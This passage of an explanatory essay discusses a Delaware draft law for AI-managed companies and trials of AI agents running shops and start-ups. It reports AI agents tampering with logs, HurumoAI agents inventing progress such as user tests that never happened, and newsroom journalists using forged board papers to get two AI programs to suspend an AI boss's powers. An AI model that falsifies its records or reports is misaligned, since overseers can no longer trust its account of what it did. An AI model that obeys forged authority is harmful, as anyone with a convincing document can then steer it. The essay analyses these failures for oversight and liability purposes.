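The member's powers may be weaker than they look. The manager has to record everything it does, so people would check on it partly by reading its own records. Fasken mentions recent reports of AI agents tampering with logs. According to WHYY, executives of Norm Ai, a company that turns laws into software and helped develop the proposal, concede in a paper that nobody can fully predict how AI agents will behave in every situation.

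Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state subcommittee behind the draft, told WHYY that critics were confusing a technical sandbox, which is a sealed computing environment, with a regulatory sandbox, which is a set of rules. The distinction is fair, and a breach of a technical sandbox is no reason to scrap the regulatory one. But an applicant who swears that it can shut down its agent is making a promise about technical containment.

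### Supporters and critics

Nay founded Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that software will make contracts and pay suppliers whether or not the law provides for it. If America offers no suitable legal form, they expect the business to move abroad or onto anonymous networks, beyond the reach of any court. Injured people can sue a company that has capital, records and a name. They note that the modern corporation was controversial when it was new.

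The argument from offshore competition is the weaker part of this case, because a business that wants to avoid the courts is unlikely to join a scheme that requires it to open its records to the state and tell every partner how to complain. The sandbox would therefore mostly attract firms already willing to follow the rules, though it could still be useful for studying them.

The argument about having somebody to sue is better, but if an ordinary company lets software buy its candles, anyone injured can already sue the company. They might do better against an AIC in some ways, because of the presumptions about intent and because an ordinary LLC generally doesn't have to keep a minimum amount of capital. But if a large company moves its riskiest software into an AIC, the injured may be able to sue only the smaller business.

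Most of the critics fear this. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and warned against "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with harm such companies might do. Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to remove it.

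Critics in Fasken's account add that damages are only part of what keeps a company from doing wrong. A director who approves a dangerous product may lose her job or go to prison, and she may have a conscience. Philosophers who set conditions for holding an organisation responsible similarly require that it can respond to moral reasons. An AIC's member would still have money at stake, but the draft doesn't require the manager to have anything that functions as a conscience.

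James Comer, the Republican chair of the main investigative committee in the House of Representatives, also objected in a letter to Governor Matt Meyer in October 2026. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that Comer feared the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also worried that hidden interests might use the rules to shut out competitors, and asked for documents going back to January 2025.

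Meyer dismissed the letter as electioneering, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). But Frank Burns, a Democrat in the state legislature, also objects to the draft. He expects its liability shield to encourage companies to use riskier models. Krista Griffith, a Democratic colleague who served on the subcommittee, replied that the draft protects people in Delaware because an AIC may not deal with the general public.

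The text supports her on this point, since an AIC can test its service only with other organisations. The San Francisco shop couldn't take part in its present form because it sells to anyone who walks in. But if a hotel bought a batch of unsafe candles, its guests would still be at risk.

LoPucki's prediction about competition between states also looks right so far. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of company would be a huge benefit, as Spotlight Delaware reports. Delaware would decide whether the trial had succeeded and would also earn money from its success, though this doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Outsiders might find it hard to check the state's judgment, because the draft exempts participants' records from Delaware's freedom of information law.

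In late October, Delaware's AI Commission still had questions about the draft law and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature. Quinn confirmed on 19 November that nobody had introduced it. Legislators may take it up when they return in January 2027, and it would need three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Trials of software as manager

People have already tried putting software in charge of small businesses, without any special law. The best known trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over the office's messaging system and searched the web for suppliers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

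Anthropic concluded in its report that it would not hire Claudius. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

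Claudius gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, and one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It failed the causal test here because, although it could state the consequence of its policy correctly, its behaviour didn't change for long.

Claudius did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. It ran on newer models, had better records of its stock and customers, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks in which it sold goods at a loss became rare. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, but this helped less. The boss cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave away more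 in refunds and store credit. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the procedures, which people had designed.

Customers who set out to exploit the system did much more damage. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let a version of Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away nearly all of its stock and buying a games console, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. When an AI boss tried to restore order, both programs accepted forged papers from a journalist. The papers stated that the business was a Delaware public benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the staff, and that its board had suspended the boss's powers.

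This matters for the Delaware draft, which gives the member the power to change the company's purpose. If a manager can't tell its member from somebody with a convincing document, anyone willing to forge one can steer it. Giving the member more power over the manager would make this worse, because a forger would gain the same power.

The San Francisco shop is a harder test because it has to pay rent and Luna hires its employees. It lost $62,000 in four months, or $15,500 a month, and at that rate the remaining $38,000 of its starting money would last about ten weeks. But new shops often lose money at first, and nobody tested a human manager in a shop with the same stock and location, so the loss doesn't show whether an experienced shopkeeper would have done better. Andon Labs has also put an AI manager in charge of a café.

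In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which AI agents held every post except his own, including chief executive and head of technology. The agents could send emails, make phone calls and write code, and each kept a document that served as its memory. After about three months they had a working prototype of a website that would waste time on the internet on a user's behalf.

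Ratliff described his experience in *Wired* and in his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents reported made-up progress, such as user tests that never happened, and stored these inventions in their memory documents, so they later treated them as facts. They did nothing unless prompted, and once started, they didn't stop on their own. When Ratliff joked that some weekend plans sounded like a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about organising one, until they had used up the $30 of computing credit he had bought. He had to get a student to write software that limited how often each agent could speak in a meeting.

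People intervened throughout these trials, for different reasons. Someone who restocks a fridge is doing physical work the software can't do, and the software's judgement may still be good. Pointing out that a payment account doesn't exist, however, corrects a failure of judgement. Ratliff's agents also needed a person to decide when they should work at all, so they were nowhere near regulating themselves, even in the modest sense of running without an administrator. Counting all these interventions together would make a company with a reliable software manager and no robots look worse than one that carried out bad decisions without help.

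The start-up Skyfall AI has announced a plan to buy an existing business and put its software in charge. If the purchase goes ahead, the business's results under the software could be compared with its earlier accounts under human managers.
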